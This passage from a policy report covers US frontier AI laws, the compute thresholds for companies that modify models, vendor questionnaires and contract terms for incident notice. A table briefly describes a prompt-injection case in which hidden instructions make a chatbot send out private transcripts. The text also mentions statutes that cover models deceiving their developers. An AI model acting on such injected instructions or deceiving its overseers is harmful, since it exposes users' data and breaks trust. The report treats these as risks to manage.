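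| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | For listed companies | Hardly at all |

Revenue does best on the first two criteria but gives almost no information about risk. The modifier's own compute comes next, except on outside verification, where total compute can do better. If a well-known model clearly exceeds 10^26 operations, anyone can tell that a fine-tuned version does too, while the modifier's own compute is usually private. The kind of test Williams and colleagues propose does poorly on the criteria because a company might learn only after training that it had created an unacceptable risk.

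A small amendment could settle most of the question by making the clause count only later training on the developer's "own" preceding model. The department could also propose a separate threshold for companies that heavily modify models, like the one in SB 1047, but its instructions don't mention such companies.

The department accepted comments on each definition until the end of May 2026. In August 2026, the review's entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still showed no filing.

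### Congress and preemption

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. As introduced, the bill has the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws and almost the same cumulative-compute clause. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. This wording is closer to Illinois's than to California's, so the dispute over inherited compute would continue under federal law.

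The bill would also affect upstream developers that let others modify their models. It treats a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or opening it to fine-tuning, as a substantial modification if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to produce a new transparency report. This is close to what Williams and colleagues recommend, because the duty falls on the company that decides to allow modification. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, and could raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds.

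Under the bill, a large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development during the previous 36 months. Spending on fine-tuning and modification counts toward the $1 billion. Company C, with $60 million in annual revenue, would pass the revenue test but probably not the spending test. If it were a frontier developer, it would still have to provide transparency and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for this part of the bill, with no exception for small developers. The main civil penalties in the three states, however, apply only to large developers.

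Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws it targets. States could still enforce general laws, rules for companies that deploy or use AI, protections for minors and their own purchasing rules. Company A would therefore still have to follow state chatbot laws.

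On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change this to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws that protect people more than the federal law does would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Under the July version, a state probably couldn't bring back something like SB 1047's fine-tuning clause if Congress had left modifiers out, but under floor preemption it could.

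The bill's prospects are uncertain. It was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

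Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests for coverage. The computing used to train the system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud rates. A company that offers the system to others must also have made $500 million or more from it in the previous year. If the operator doesn't have to be the company that trained the system, a successful integrator could be covered without training anything.

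Earlier attempts at preemption were broader. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as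 States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that states still lead on AI rules because Congress has passed no comprehensive law. Unless Congress or a court intervenes before 1 January, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect before it is settled whether they cover companies that modify models.

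## How customers turn the laws into vendor questions

A bank's procurement team can copy a duty from any of the state laws into its questionnaire and send the same question to Companies A, B, C and D, although at most two of them could owe that duty. The team can do this before courts or legislators settle which companies the laws cover.

### Why buyers ask companies outside the laws

Customers can now request documents that developers did not have to publish before 2026. In *Unlocking AI Transparency*, Clearwater tells companies that use AI to expect "unprecedented access" to developers' risk assessments, and advises them to add "SB 53-style transparency documentation" to their procurement checklists. Clearwater also lists incident notifications among the benefits, but this is too optimistic. Developers report critical safety incidents to California, which will publish only anonymised summaries,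 starting in 2027. Customers who want to be notified directly need a contract that requires it.

The statutes also save drafting time. A question about incidents needs a definition of an incident and a deadline, and the state laws contain both. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, describes SB 53 as a "statute-backed yardstick" for checking vendors and has published seven questions based on it.

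The third reason is that buyers want one form for all their suppliers. A bank with 600 suppliers doesn't know in advance which of them train models. Secure Privacy notes that developers determine for themselves whether they meet the $500 million revenue threshold and don't have to tell customers. New York's public list of filers will identify the largest developers, but not the companies that build on their models.

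HSCC's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns of a similar problem in health care, where hospitals and other care organisations often can't see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors, offshore development and open-source software. Sending every supplier the same AI questions is an easy way to start identifying these components.

### What advisers have told buyers

Law firms began recommending such questions as soon as California's legislature passed SB 53. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, advised employers to ask vendors whether they comply with "SB 53-style frameworks and incident reporting". The firm also expected vendors to repeat the disclosures the law requires in their own documents about their models.

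The word "style" makes the question ambiguous. A company can comply with SB 53 only if the law applies to it, but any company can write a document that resembles a frontier AI framework. Company A could truthfully answer "no", "not applicable" or "yes, we have something similar", depending on how it read the question.

Other advisers focused on contracts. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* addresses businesses that use AI for purposes such as underwriting, credit decisions and fraud detection. It advises them to review their vendors' obligations and flow-down clauses, and to expect stronger security terms and shorter deadlines for incident notices. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* suggests contract terms that require developers to provide their frameworks and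 transparency reports.

The most detailed list comes from Onit, a legal software company. It recommends that buyers require frameworks, testing summaries, controls on model weights, audit rights "where appropriate" and whistleblower terms. It also recommends incident clauses with definitions "aligned to SB 53", which would be too narrow for most buyers. If Company A's chatbot showed one bank customer another customer's balance, the bank would want to know that day, but the event would fall far short of a critical safety incident under SB 53.

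When Newsom signed the law, the trade news site CIO Dive quoted two people on what it means for business customers. Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, said businesses using the models need to follow the new frameworks because developers will disclose restrictions on how customers may use their models. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, said businesses should adapt their procurement and risk management and read the transparency reports closely.

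Schloetzer also said companies that run large data centres or fine-tune large models might have to hire third-party auditors. SB 53 does not require third-party audits, and running a data centre does not make a company a frontier developer.

Fisher Phillips, McGuireWoods and Onit advise buyers on what to do but don't name any that have done it. Law firms and software companies also gain work when customers review more vendors, so the amount of advice is weak evidence of what customers ask.

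### From statutory duty to vendor question

Secure Privacy wrote its questions for companies that buy from frontier developers, and the questions work well for that purpose. They cause difficulty when a buyer sends the same wording to every software supplier.

The table shows how each duty might look if copied into a question, and how a buyer could rewrite that question for a downstream company. The copied questions about frameworks, transparency reports, incidents and whistleblowers are shortened from Secure Privacy's versions. The other three turn the statutory duty into a question in the same way. A SOC 2 report is an outside accountant's report on a service company's controls. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

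| Statutory duty | Question as copied | Question that fits a downstream company | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Have you published your annual frontier AI framework, and which catastrophic risks does it cover? | Which upstream models does the product use, and how did you decide that they were suitable? | List of models and versions; links to their developers' frameworks; the company's own AI risk policy |
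| Transparency report | Did you publish a transparency report before deploying your model? | Does our intended use fit the uses and restrictions that the upstream developer published? What did you change? | The upstream report; a short comparison with the customer's use; a description of instructions, tools and fine-tuning |
| Third-party assessment | Which outside evaluators assessed your model for catastrophic risk? | Who outside your company has tested this product, and what did they find? | Red-team or penetration test report, with its date, scope and fixes |
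| Incident reporting | What would trigger a report to California's Office of Emergency Services? | How soon will you tell us about a failure that affects our data or users, and how do you alert the upstream developer? | Incident plan; notice period in the contract; contact at the upstream developer |
| Security of model weights | How do you protect unreleased model weights? | Do you hold any weights? If not, how do you protect your access keys, your instructions and our data? | Diagram of where the model runs; access records; SOC 2 report |
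| Whistleblower channel | Do you have an anonymous channel for staff who report catastrophic risk? | How can staff raise a concern about the AI product, and who investigates it? | Written policy; name or role of the person responsible |
| Illinois audit | Has an independent auditor checked your compliance with your framework this year? | Which independent audits cover this product, and did they include its AI features? | Audit report and its statement of scope |

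Almost every vendor would answer "no" to some of the copied questions. For example, the Illinois audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, so even the largest developers could truthfully say in 2027 that they had not yet had an audit.

Company C is the exception to the third column because it holds a model's weights and has trained them heavily. The copied questions about weight security and outside evaluation suit it almost unchanged. The rewritten questions would let C describe its product without explaining how it tested the underlying model.

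Copied questions can also repeat mistakes in the summaries they come from. Secure Privacy's table of duties lists the anonymous internal channel as a requirement for all frontier developers, but SB 53 requires it only of large ones. A buyer using that table could mark down a small frontier developer for lacking a channel it isn't required to have.

*The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026* (Braidwood, 2026) offers a template of more than 80 questions. It links one about public safety evaluations to "CA SB 1047", a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The question is reasonable, but there is no such law for a vendor to comply with.

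### What the standard questionnaires ask

Many buyers start from a standard questionnaire rather than write their own. The published descriptions of the main questionnaires do not name the California, New York or Illinois laws. The questionnaires rely instead on broader standards, especially the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Both cover any organisation using AI.

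The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a widely used security questionnaire for cloud services and released the latest AI version in June 2026. Each question in its *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) checks a particular control, and the form has a section where the company justifies its answers with evidence. One sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" The Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) lists ISO 42001, NIST's framework and a German government standard for AI cloud services among its sources, and says companies can use the questions on themselves or on their vendors.

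The accompanying audit instructions, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), distinguish between training a model and using one. They divide companies that build AI applications into three groups for checks on the security of model training.

For a company that only uses a model, training security is "Not Directly Applicable". The auditor instead checks whether the company investigated the model's provider, by reading its contracts, certifications and audit reports. A company that fine-tunes a model is responsible for the security of its own fine-tuning, and must also have investigated the original model's provider. The few companies that train a whole model follow the instructions for model providers.

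Company A belongs in the first group and Company B in the second. Company C is harder to place because its further training went far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes foundational or fine-tuned models. Company C would fit that definition if it distributed its model, and a buyer could then use the stricter instructions.

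The rest of the application guidelines resemble the duties in the state laws but do not mention catastrophic risk. Auditors look for an independent assessment at least once a year, records of red-teaming, checks that an upstream model has not been altered, and an incident plan that explains how the company will notify affected customers and suppliers.

Shared Assessments' Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire covers 21 areas of risk. The *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists artificial intelligence and "Nth Party Management", meaning a supplier's own suppliers, as two areas. Both could prompt questions about an upstream model. The questions are not public, and a one-year corporate licence costs $7,000.

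Shared Assessments publishes the list of laws and standards that SIG maps to. It includes ISO 42001, NIST's AI framework, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance and New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies, but not the EU AI Act or any state frontier law. Timing explains part of this, because the 2026 edition was released on 19 September 2025, ten days before Newsom signed SB 53, according to Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook*.

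**HECVAT.** EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* is a vendor questionnaire for universities, free to colleges and to the companies that sell to them. Version 4 added 32 questions about AI, in a form of 321 questions, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide that the software company SaltyCloud has since updated.

Vendors see the AI questions only if their product uses AI or will within 12 months. The form then separates products built on language models from those that use other kinds of machine learning. Its topics include whether the vendor can switch off an AI feature quickly, whether it trains models on what users type, and what risks come from its own AI suppliers. A vendor that answers "no" has to explain what it does instead, which lets an integrator describe its position.

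**Financial companies.** Banks tend to ask about changes to a model. RiskTemplate's *Third Party AI Vendor Risk Assessment Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2026) recommends asking whether a vendor tells clients before it updates a model, because US guidance on model risk calls for banks to assess material changes. It also recommends asking for red-team results. The state laws similarly require a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but a bank also needs to know about much smaller changes, such as Company A switching from one upstream model to another.

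Other financial forms are newer. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, a page that compiles other organisations' findings, mentions a three-tier vendor evaluation by FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing security information. The page also reports that insurance regulators began testing an AI evaluation tool in 12 states in March 2026. The tool's four parts cover a company's AI uses, governance, high-risk systems and data origins. It is for regulators examining insurers, but an insurer that has to complete it will probably pass some questions to its suppliers.

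Commercial forms use plainer wording. Delinea's *Essential AI questions for a comprehensive vendor security assessment* asks for the "name, version, and type" of each generative model. ProcessUnity, which sells vendor-risk software, asks whether the supplier logs every model version. Aona, another template publisher, asks whether the vendor publishes "model cards or transparency reports", which comes close to the statutory duty without citing a law.

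Questions tied to a statute also go out of date. Braidwood's template, updated in April 2026, asks how a vendor complies with the safe harbour in Colorado's AI Act. According to SaltyCloud, Colorado repealed and replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. A question about NIST's framework would still have applied after the change.

### Government buyers

The US General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for federal agencies, and its standard contract terms apply to many software companies. In June 2026 it published a proposed clause for contracts in which a language model processes government data. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that GSA had circulated earlier versions in January and March. Comments on the June version were due by 3 August.

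The proposal expressly covers integrators. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the proposal distinguishes a model's developer from the companies that operate the model, integrate it or provide it as a service. A contractor would have to identify every language model it used and the company in each role within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract gave another date. The contractor would also have to oversee those companies, either through flow-down clauses or by having them attest that they meet the requirements.

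If Company A sold its chatbot to a federal agency, it would have to name its upstream developer and probably the cloud platform. It would have to report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours, send daily updates after that, and give 30 days' notice of a planned material change. New York and Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline, but the federal requirement covers a much wider range of incidents, including a leak of one agency's chat records.

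The proposal would also require the contractor to disclose whether anyone had modified or configured the model to comply with laws or policies other than those of the US federal government. Most buyers who ask about SB 53 treat compliance as a good sign, but here the agency seems to want to know whether a state or foreign rule has affected the model's answers. For SB 53 alone, the truthful answer would often be "no", because a developer can meet the law's publication and reporting requirements without changing its model. Rules that affect a model's content or behaviour would be more likely to lead to a "yes".

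GSA was not sure that suppliers would understand the proposal, so it asked them, "Do you understand how to implement the flowdown clauses?" The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems", and Venable finds that the June version appears to have dropped the requirement to use them.

State and local forms mostly ask about the model itself. State agencies use the California Department of Technology's *GenAI Risk Assessment* (January 2025) for their own projects. It follows NIST's framework and predates SB 53 by eight months. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* asks for the training data sets, their sources and the training data's cutoff date. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet* includes a sample answer from a fictitious company, which describes a single model that classifies audio clips.

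An integrator that uses a closed language model may be unable to complete the training-data questions in Virginia's form. It can pass on what the model's developer has published and may know the data's cutoff date, but it can't list data sets that the developer keeps secret. If the integrator also sells in the EU, the documentation that the developer must give system builders would cover the type and origin of the data.

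### How common the practice is

There appears to be no published survey of how many customers ask about the frontier laws. The nearest figure comes from a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by Ethisphere, a business ethics company, and two partners. State of AI reports that 15% of them had AI clauses in their vendor codes of conduct and 14% had audited at least half of their vendors. The survey counted AI clauses of any kind, and SB 53 was not yet in force. State of AI predicts that the share with AI clauses will reach 70% by 2027.

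Universities ask suppliers general questions about AI. UMass requires every supplier with an AI or machine learning product to complete the HECVAT questionnaire. SaltyCloud's guide counts more than 250 institutions on the list of HECVAT users. It also reports that 63% of institutions either consider AI in procurement or plan to. The guide gives the same 63% for institutions without a formal process for supplier risk, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

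A few buyers publish their vendor questionnaires. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026), from July, asks which guidelines a vendor followed and gives NIST's framework, the OECD's AI principles and the EU AI Act as examples. It doesn't mention any state frontier law, although SB 53 had been in force for six months by then. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) bases its questionnaire on its own ethical principles for AI.

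These examples don't represent all buyers, because universities, governments and non-profits are more likely to publish their forms than banks and insurers. A private bank may have been asking about SB 53 since January without any public record of it. A court dispute over a false answer would be public, but none seems to have been reported, which isn't surprising because California's law is less than a year old and the other two haven't taken effect.

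On this evidence, customers commonly ask vendors about the upstream model, testing and incident notice, but they probably still rarely cite a state frontier law by name. Such citations may become more frequent after 1 January, when New York's law takes effect and buyers update their forms for the new year.

### Whether copied questions are a category error

Critics of copied questions can argue that the buyer has confused a company that uses a frontier model with one that develops it. The state duties concern the training of very large models, the protection of their weights and their potential to cause mass harm. Company A controls none of these, so the bank would learn more by asking about the parts of the service that Company A does control than by asking about its frontier AI framework.

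The error can lower a vendor's score. Braidwood's template scores every answer from 0 to 4 and gives the compliance section, which has eight questions, 15% of the total. Suppose the bank added eight questions about the state laws to that section. If A scored 4 on every original question and 0 on every new one, its average for the section would be 2, the score at which the template requires the vendor to fix its gaps. A would lose 7.5 points out of 100 and couldn't recover them, because it can't write a framework for a model it doesn't train.

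Questions copied from the laws can also make a vendor look safer than it is. A vendor could answer every one by pointing to its upstream developer's documents, which may be excellent, without describing its own instructions, search tool and filters. Braidwood warns buyers about vendors who say they "inherit" a major provider's security. Purdue University gives a similar example of a weak answer, in which the vendor relies on the "built-in safety features" of the underlying model.

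Even a badly aimed question can produce useful information. To explain why it has no transparency report, A has to identify the model it uses and find the developer's report. If it has read that report, it can say whether the bank's use falls within the published restrictions. A vendor that doesn't know which version of a model it runs, or has never checked the restrictions, will struggle to answer. The hospitals that HSCC describes lack this information.

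Purdue University's examples of good answers illustrate this knowledge. In one, the vendor names GPT-4 as the base model, says it added about 500 internal policy documents for the model to search, and states that it trains on no student data. In another, the vendor promises to keep using its current version until a new model passes the vendor's own tests. A vendor could give answers like these without any framework.

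The reply supports asking about the upstream model more than it supports copying the statutes. Delinea's one-line question gets the model's name and version directly. Questions copied from the statutes work only if the form has space for an explanation and someone reads it. If the form has only tick boxes, an honest "no" from Company A looks the same as a "no" from a frontier developer that has broken the law.

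Secure Privacy advises buyers to treat a vendor's failure to answer as informative, since a large frontier developer that complies has no reason to be vague about a document it has published. That advice is sensible when the vendor is such a developer, but a vague reply from an integrator is harder to interpret. The person completing the form may not understand the question, or the company's agreement with its upstream developer may prevent it from naming the model.

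The copied questions are appropriate for Company C, which controls the weights, is probably a provider of a model with systemic risk in the EU, and may be a frontier developer in the United States. If the bank deleted every question based on the frontier laws, it would no longer ask them of the supplier for which they matter most.

The objection is therefore right about Companies A and D, mostly right about B and wrong about C. A buyer can keep one form and avoid the problem by first asking whether the supplier only uses models, fine-tunes them or trains them, as the Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines do. A second question could ask whether the supplier itself used more than 10^25 operations to train any model in the product. Very few suppliers would say yes, but C would, and so would Cursor if the estimates for Composer 2.5 are roughly right. The bank could send those suppliers the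 questions about frameworks, outside evaluation and weight security, and everyone else the questions in the third column of the table.

The bank still needs its own checks, even if a vendor gives good answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely only on its provider's audits. Before signing with Company A, the bank could spend an afternoon asking the chatbot for other customers' account details, since the questions copied from the state laws don't cover that risk.

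## What a company outside the laws can answer and promise

Company A can answer the bank's question about SB 53 truthfully in a few sentences. Answering "Yes, we comply with SB 53" would mislead the bank, and answering only "not applicable" would give it almost no information.

### Two answers to avoid

A might tick "yes" in good faith, reasoning that a company with no duties under a law can't break it. But the bank will probably take the answer to mean that A has a frontier AI framework and a process for reporting critical safety incidents to the state. If the bank attaches the completed form to the contract, the answer may become a warranty, a contractual promise that a fact is true. The bank could then claim damages without showing that A meant to mislead it. If A knew the answer was wrong, the bank could also allege fraud, and courts often refuse to apply a contract's liability cap to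 fraud.

Consumer protection law may apply too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the states have similar statutes, some of which protect business buyers. The FTC has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a former arrangement for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. A false claim of complying with SB 53 is similar to those, although no regulator appears to have acted on one yet. The risk is higher if A puts the claim on its website, where every customer can read it, than if it makes the claim only on one bank's form.

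California's AI Transparency Act temporarily exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, and a provider that falsely claims the exemption faces a $50,000 penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The frontier laws have no similar penalty for a company they don't cover that claims to comply.

"Not applicable" is accurate for A, but the bank can't tell whether A checked the definition or guessed. Company C might give the same answer and could be wrong.

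### What a good answer contains

A good answer gives the company's status and the reason for it, names the upstream model and version, and links to the upstream developer's documents. It also describes the company's own controls and admits what the company doesn't know. Company A could write:

> No. SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. We have never trained a model. Our chatbot uses [model and version] from [developer], through its API. The developer's frontier AI framework and transparency report are at [links]; we last read them on 3 November. We control the chatbot's instructions, search tool and filters, and an outside firm tested them in September. We don't know how much computing power the developer used, and we haven't checked its compliance ourselves.

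If A explains why it is outside the law, the bank can check the answer against the statute. The model version matters because a developer's transparency report covers a particular model, and A's chatbot may run an older one. The date matters because developers revise their frameworks.

Without the last sentence, the bank could argue that A had vouched for the developer by linking to its documents. For the same reason, A shouldn't write "we use an SB 53-compliant model". It can say that the developer claims to comply, and link to the claim. If A's contract with the developer bars it from naming the model, A should say so and offer the name under a confidentiality agreement.

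### A six-question form

Suppose the bank cuts its form to six questions about the frontier laws. The table summarises truthful answers from A and shows how B's and C's would differ.

| Question | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do you comply with the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws? | They don't apply, because A has never trained a model | They don't apply; B fine-tuned a model with about 2 × 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of the threshold | Status uncertain; C gives both compute figures and the reading it relies on |
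| 2. Have you published a frontier AI framework? | No; links to the developer's and attaches A's own AI risk policy | Same as A | No, and with $60 million in revenue it wouldn't need one even if covered; attaches its own safety policy |
| 3. Is there a transparency report for the model? | Links to the developer's report and compares the bank's use with the published restrictions | Links to the report on the original model and describes the fine-tuning, which the report doesn't cover | The state laws required none for the original model; C links to any report it has published itself |
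| 4. Who outside your company has tested it? | An outside firm tested the chatbot; A relies on the developer's published tests of the model | Adds any test of whether fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals | Names whoever tested the modified model for dangerous abilities, or says nobody did |
| 5. How soon will you report a critical safety incident? | Offers notice of a much wider range of events, counted from when A learns of them | Same as A | Same, plus theft of the weights it holds |
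| 6. What data trained the model? | A trained nothing; links to the developer's summary and can't list undisclosed data | Describes its 20,000 clauses and says whether any came from customers | Describes its reinforcement learning tasks and any synthetic data |

C should call its status uncertain only in answer to the first question. It could write:

> We trained an open-weight model further, using 5 × 10^25 operations. Its original developer used about 6 × 10^25. We would be a frontier developer only if both figures count toward our total. Our lawyers think only our own figure counts, but no court or regulator has decided this. We publish the basic transparency report anyway, and we will tell you if our status changes.

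C can say this only if it publishes the report. A cautious buyer may mark C down for the word "uncertain", but a flat "no" would be riskier, because a court could later find it wrong in every contract that contains it.

C also has to be more careful than A with the fourth question. Either company would face a contract claim if it exaggerated its testing, but C might also violate SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk if it turned out to be a frontier developer.

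B can answer the first question with a plain "no", since the argument that a small fine-tune makes it a frontier developer is weak. It should still state its compute figure, so a bank that reads the laws differently can ask about it.

### Other transparency laws still apply

A company that can truthfully say none of the three frontier laws covers it may still have to make a public disclosure under California's AB 2013, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data on their websites, and it has no compute or revenue threshold. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) gives the text of the law, which defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a system or service for use by members of the public. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system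 does or how well it does it, and the definition expressly includes the results of fine-tuning.

The summary covers twelve points, including the data's sources and approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. Law firms noticed early that the law could affect companies that build on other people's models. Foley & Lardner says in *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) that fine-tuning a third party's model can trigger the law, and Goodwin (2025) thinks the law could reach "a vast array of businesses".

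Company B's fine-tuning is probably a substantial modification, because B did it to make the model better at reviewing contracts. It is less clear whether B's users are members of the public, since B sells to businesses. The definition excludes only a company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff, and the hospital exclusion would be unnecessary if professional users never counted. Publishing the summary would be sensible, because describing 20,000 clauses isn't much work.

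It is also unclear how far back B's summary must go. The duty covers data "used by the developer" to train the system, which suggests that B need describe only its own clauses. But the summary must also cover the datasets used in the system's "development", which could include the original training data. Goodwin warns that companies relying on third-party pretrained models may find it practically impossible to verify licences or check for personal information. B can link to the upstream developer's summary and say it hasn't verified it.

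Even Company A may be a developer under AB 2013, because it designed and coded a chatbot that the bank's customers use. A hasn't trained anything in the ordinary sense, but the law's definition of training includes "testing" and "validating". If A tested the chatbot on 2,000 sample questions, it might have to describe them, which it could do in a short notice on its website. C would have much more to describe. D probably isn't a developer, because it only resells.

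AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that a legislative analysis identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it. AB 2013 also has no exemption for trade secrets, which Perkins Coie calls unusual.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law, on free speech grounds. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, finding that the company hadn't shown it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The company appealed, and at a hearing on 18 November the appeal judges appeared sceptical of its arguments (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They hadn't ruled by 28 November. A broad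 free speech ruling for the company could also weaken the three frontier laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Until the court rules, vendors should treat AB 2013 as in force when answering questions about it.

Other laws apply to companies that use chatbots. From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1609 will cover private businesses with over $500 million in national revenue that serve customers in the state. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), these businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If a customer asks for a person, they must also try to connect the customer to one within 15 minutes, or let the customer book an appointment within one business day.

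If the bank is that large and has customers in California, these duties apply to it. It needs A's help to meet them, because A's software has to display the disclosure and pass on the request for a person. A can promise both features, but it shouldn't promise the 15 minutes, because the bank decides how many people answer its phones.

The amended AI Transparency Act may affect A directly. Since 30 September 2026 it has applied to anyone who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, without the earlier threshold of one million monthly users. Its main disclosure duties concern images, video and audio, so A has little to do for its text chatbot. If A added a spoken version, it would probably have to embed hidden data about the audio's origin and offer a free tool for checking it.

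The same rule about lawsuits also applies to A, B, C and the bank. Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

### Why "critical safety incident" is a poor contract term

Suppose the bank's contract requires A to report every "critical safety incident", as SB 53 defines it, within 72 hours. Under the definition in the text on Counsel Stack, this clause would not secure prompt notice of the AI failures a bank is most likely to care about.

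| Event | Would A have to report it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the chatbot sends out private transcripts | No |
| The chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee to 10,000 customers | No |
| Thieves copy the upstream model's weights | No, unless the theft results in death or bodily injury |
| The model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Yes |

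The clause might never apply, because every part of the definition depends on a frontier model. If A's upstream developer used only 8 × 10^25 operations for its model, no event involving that model could meet the definition.

Copying a summary of the law instead of its text would change which incidents a contract covers. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) describes the incidents as model behaviour that "results in or materially risks" death, serious injury or loss of control, but the statute covers risk alone only when a model deceives its developer. A contract based on the summary would cover many more near misses, and the parties could disagree later about which version they meant.

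A more useful clause starts from what could harm the bank. In plain words, A would promise to tell the bank when it knows, or has good reason to believe, that:

- someone has seen, taken or changed the bank's data through the chatbot without permission;
- the chatbot has done something it had no authority to do, such as changing a customer's address;
- the same wrong or harmful answer has reached more than an agreed number of customers;
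- the chatbot's filters or access controls have failed for longer than an agreed time;
- the upstream developer or cloud platform has told A about a problem that could affect the bank.

The "good reason to believe" wording comes from the New York and Illinois laws and is worth borrowing because it keeps a vendor from delaying notice until it finishes investigating. A's first notice would identify the model version, describe what A knows so far and say when the next update will come. A would also keep the relevant logs. The agreed numbers matter because a bank that receives a notice about every wrong answer will soon stop reading the notices.

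### How quickly a vendor can promise notice

Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* advises businesses to align their incident plans with the Illinois law's 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, but those deadlines apply only to notifying public authorities.

Banks have their own reason to ask for notice in less than 72 hours. A federal rule adopted in 2021 gives a US bank 36 hours to notify its regulator after determining that a serious computer security incident has occurred. If A took 72 hours to tell the bank about a suspected leak, the bank would lose time it needed to assess the incident.

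Upstream developers promise less in their published terms. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026, supplements its services agreement with business customers. In ConductAtlas' archived copy, *OpenAI Data Processing Addendum*, OpenAI promises to notify customers "without undue delay" after learning of a security incident that affects their personal data. The promise sets no deadline in hours and doesn't cover a model that starts giving dangerous answers without exposing anyone's data.

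| Source | Time limit | What it covers | Who receives the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents | Public authorities |
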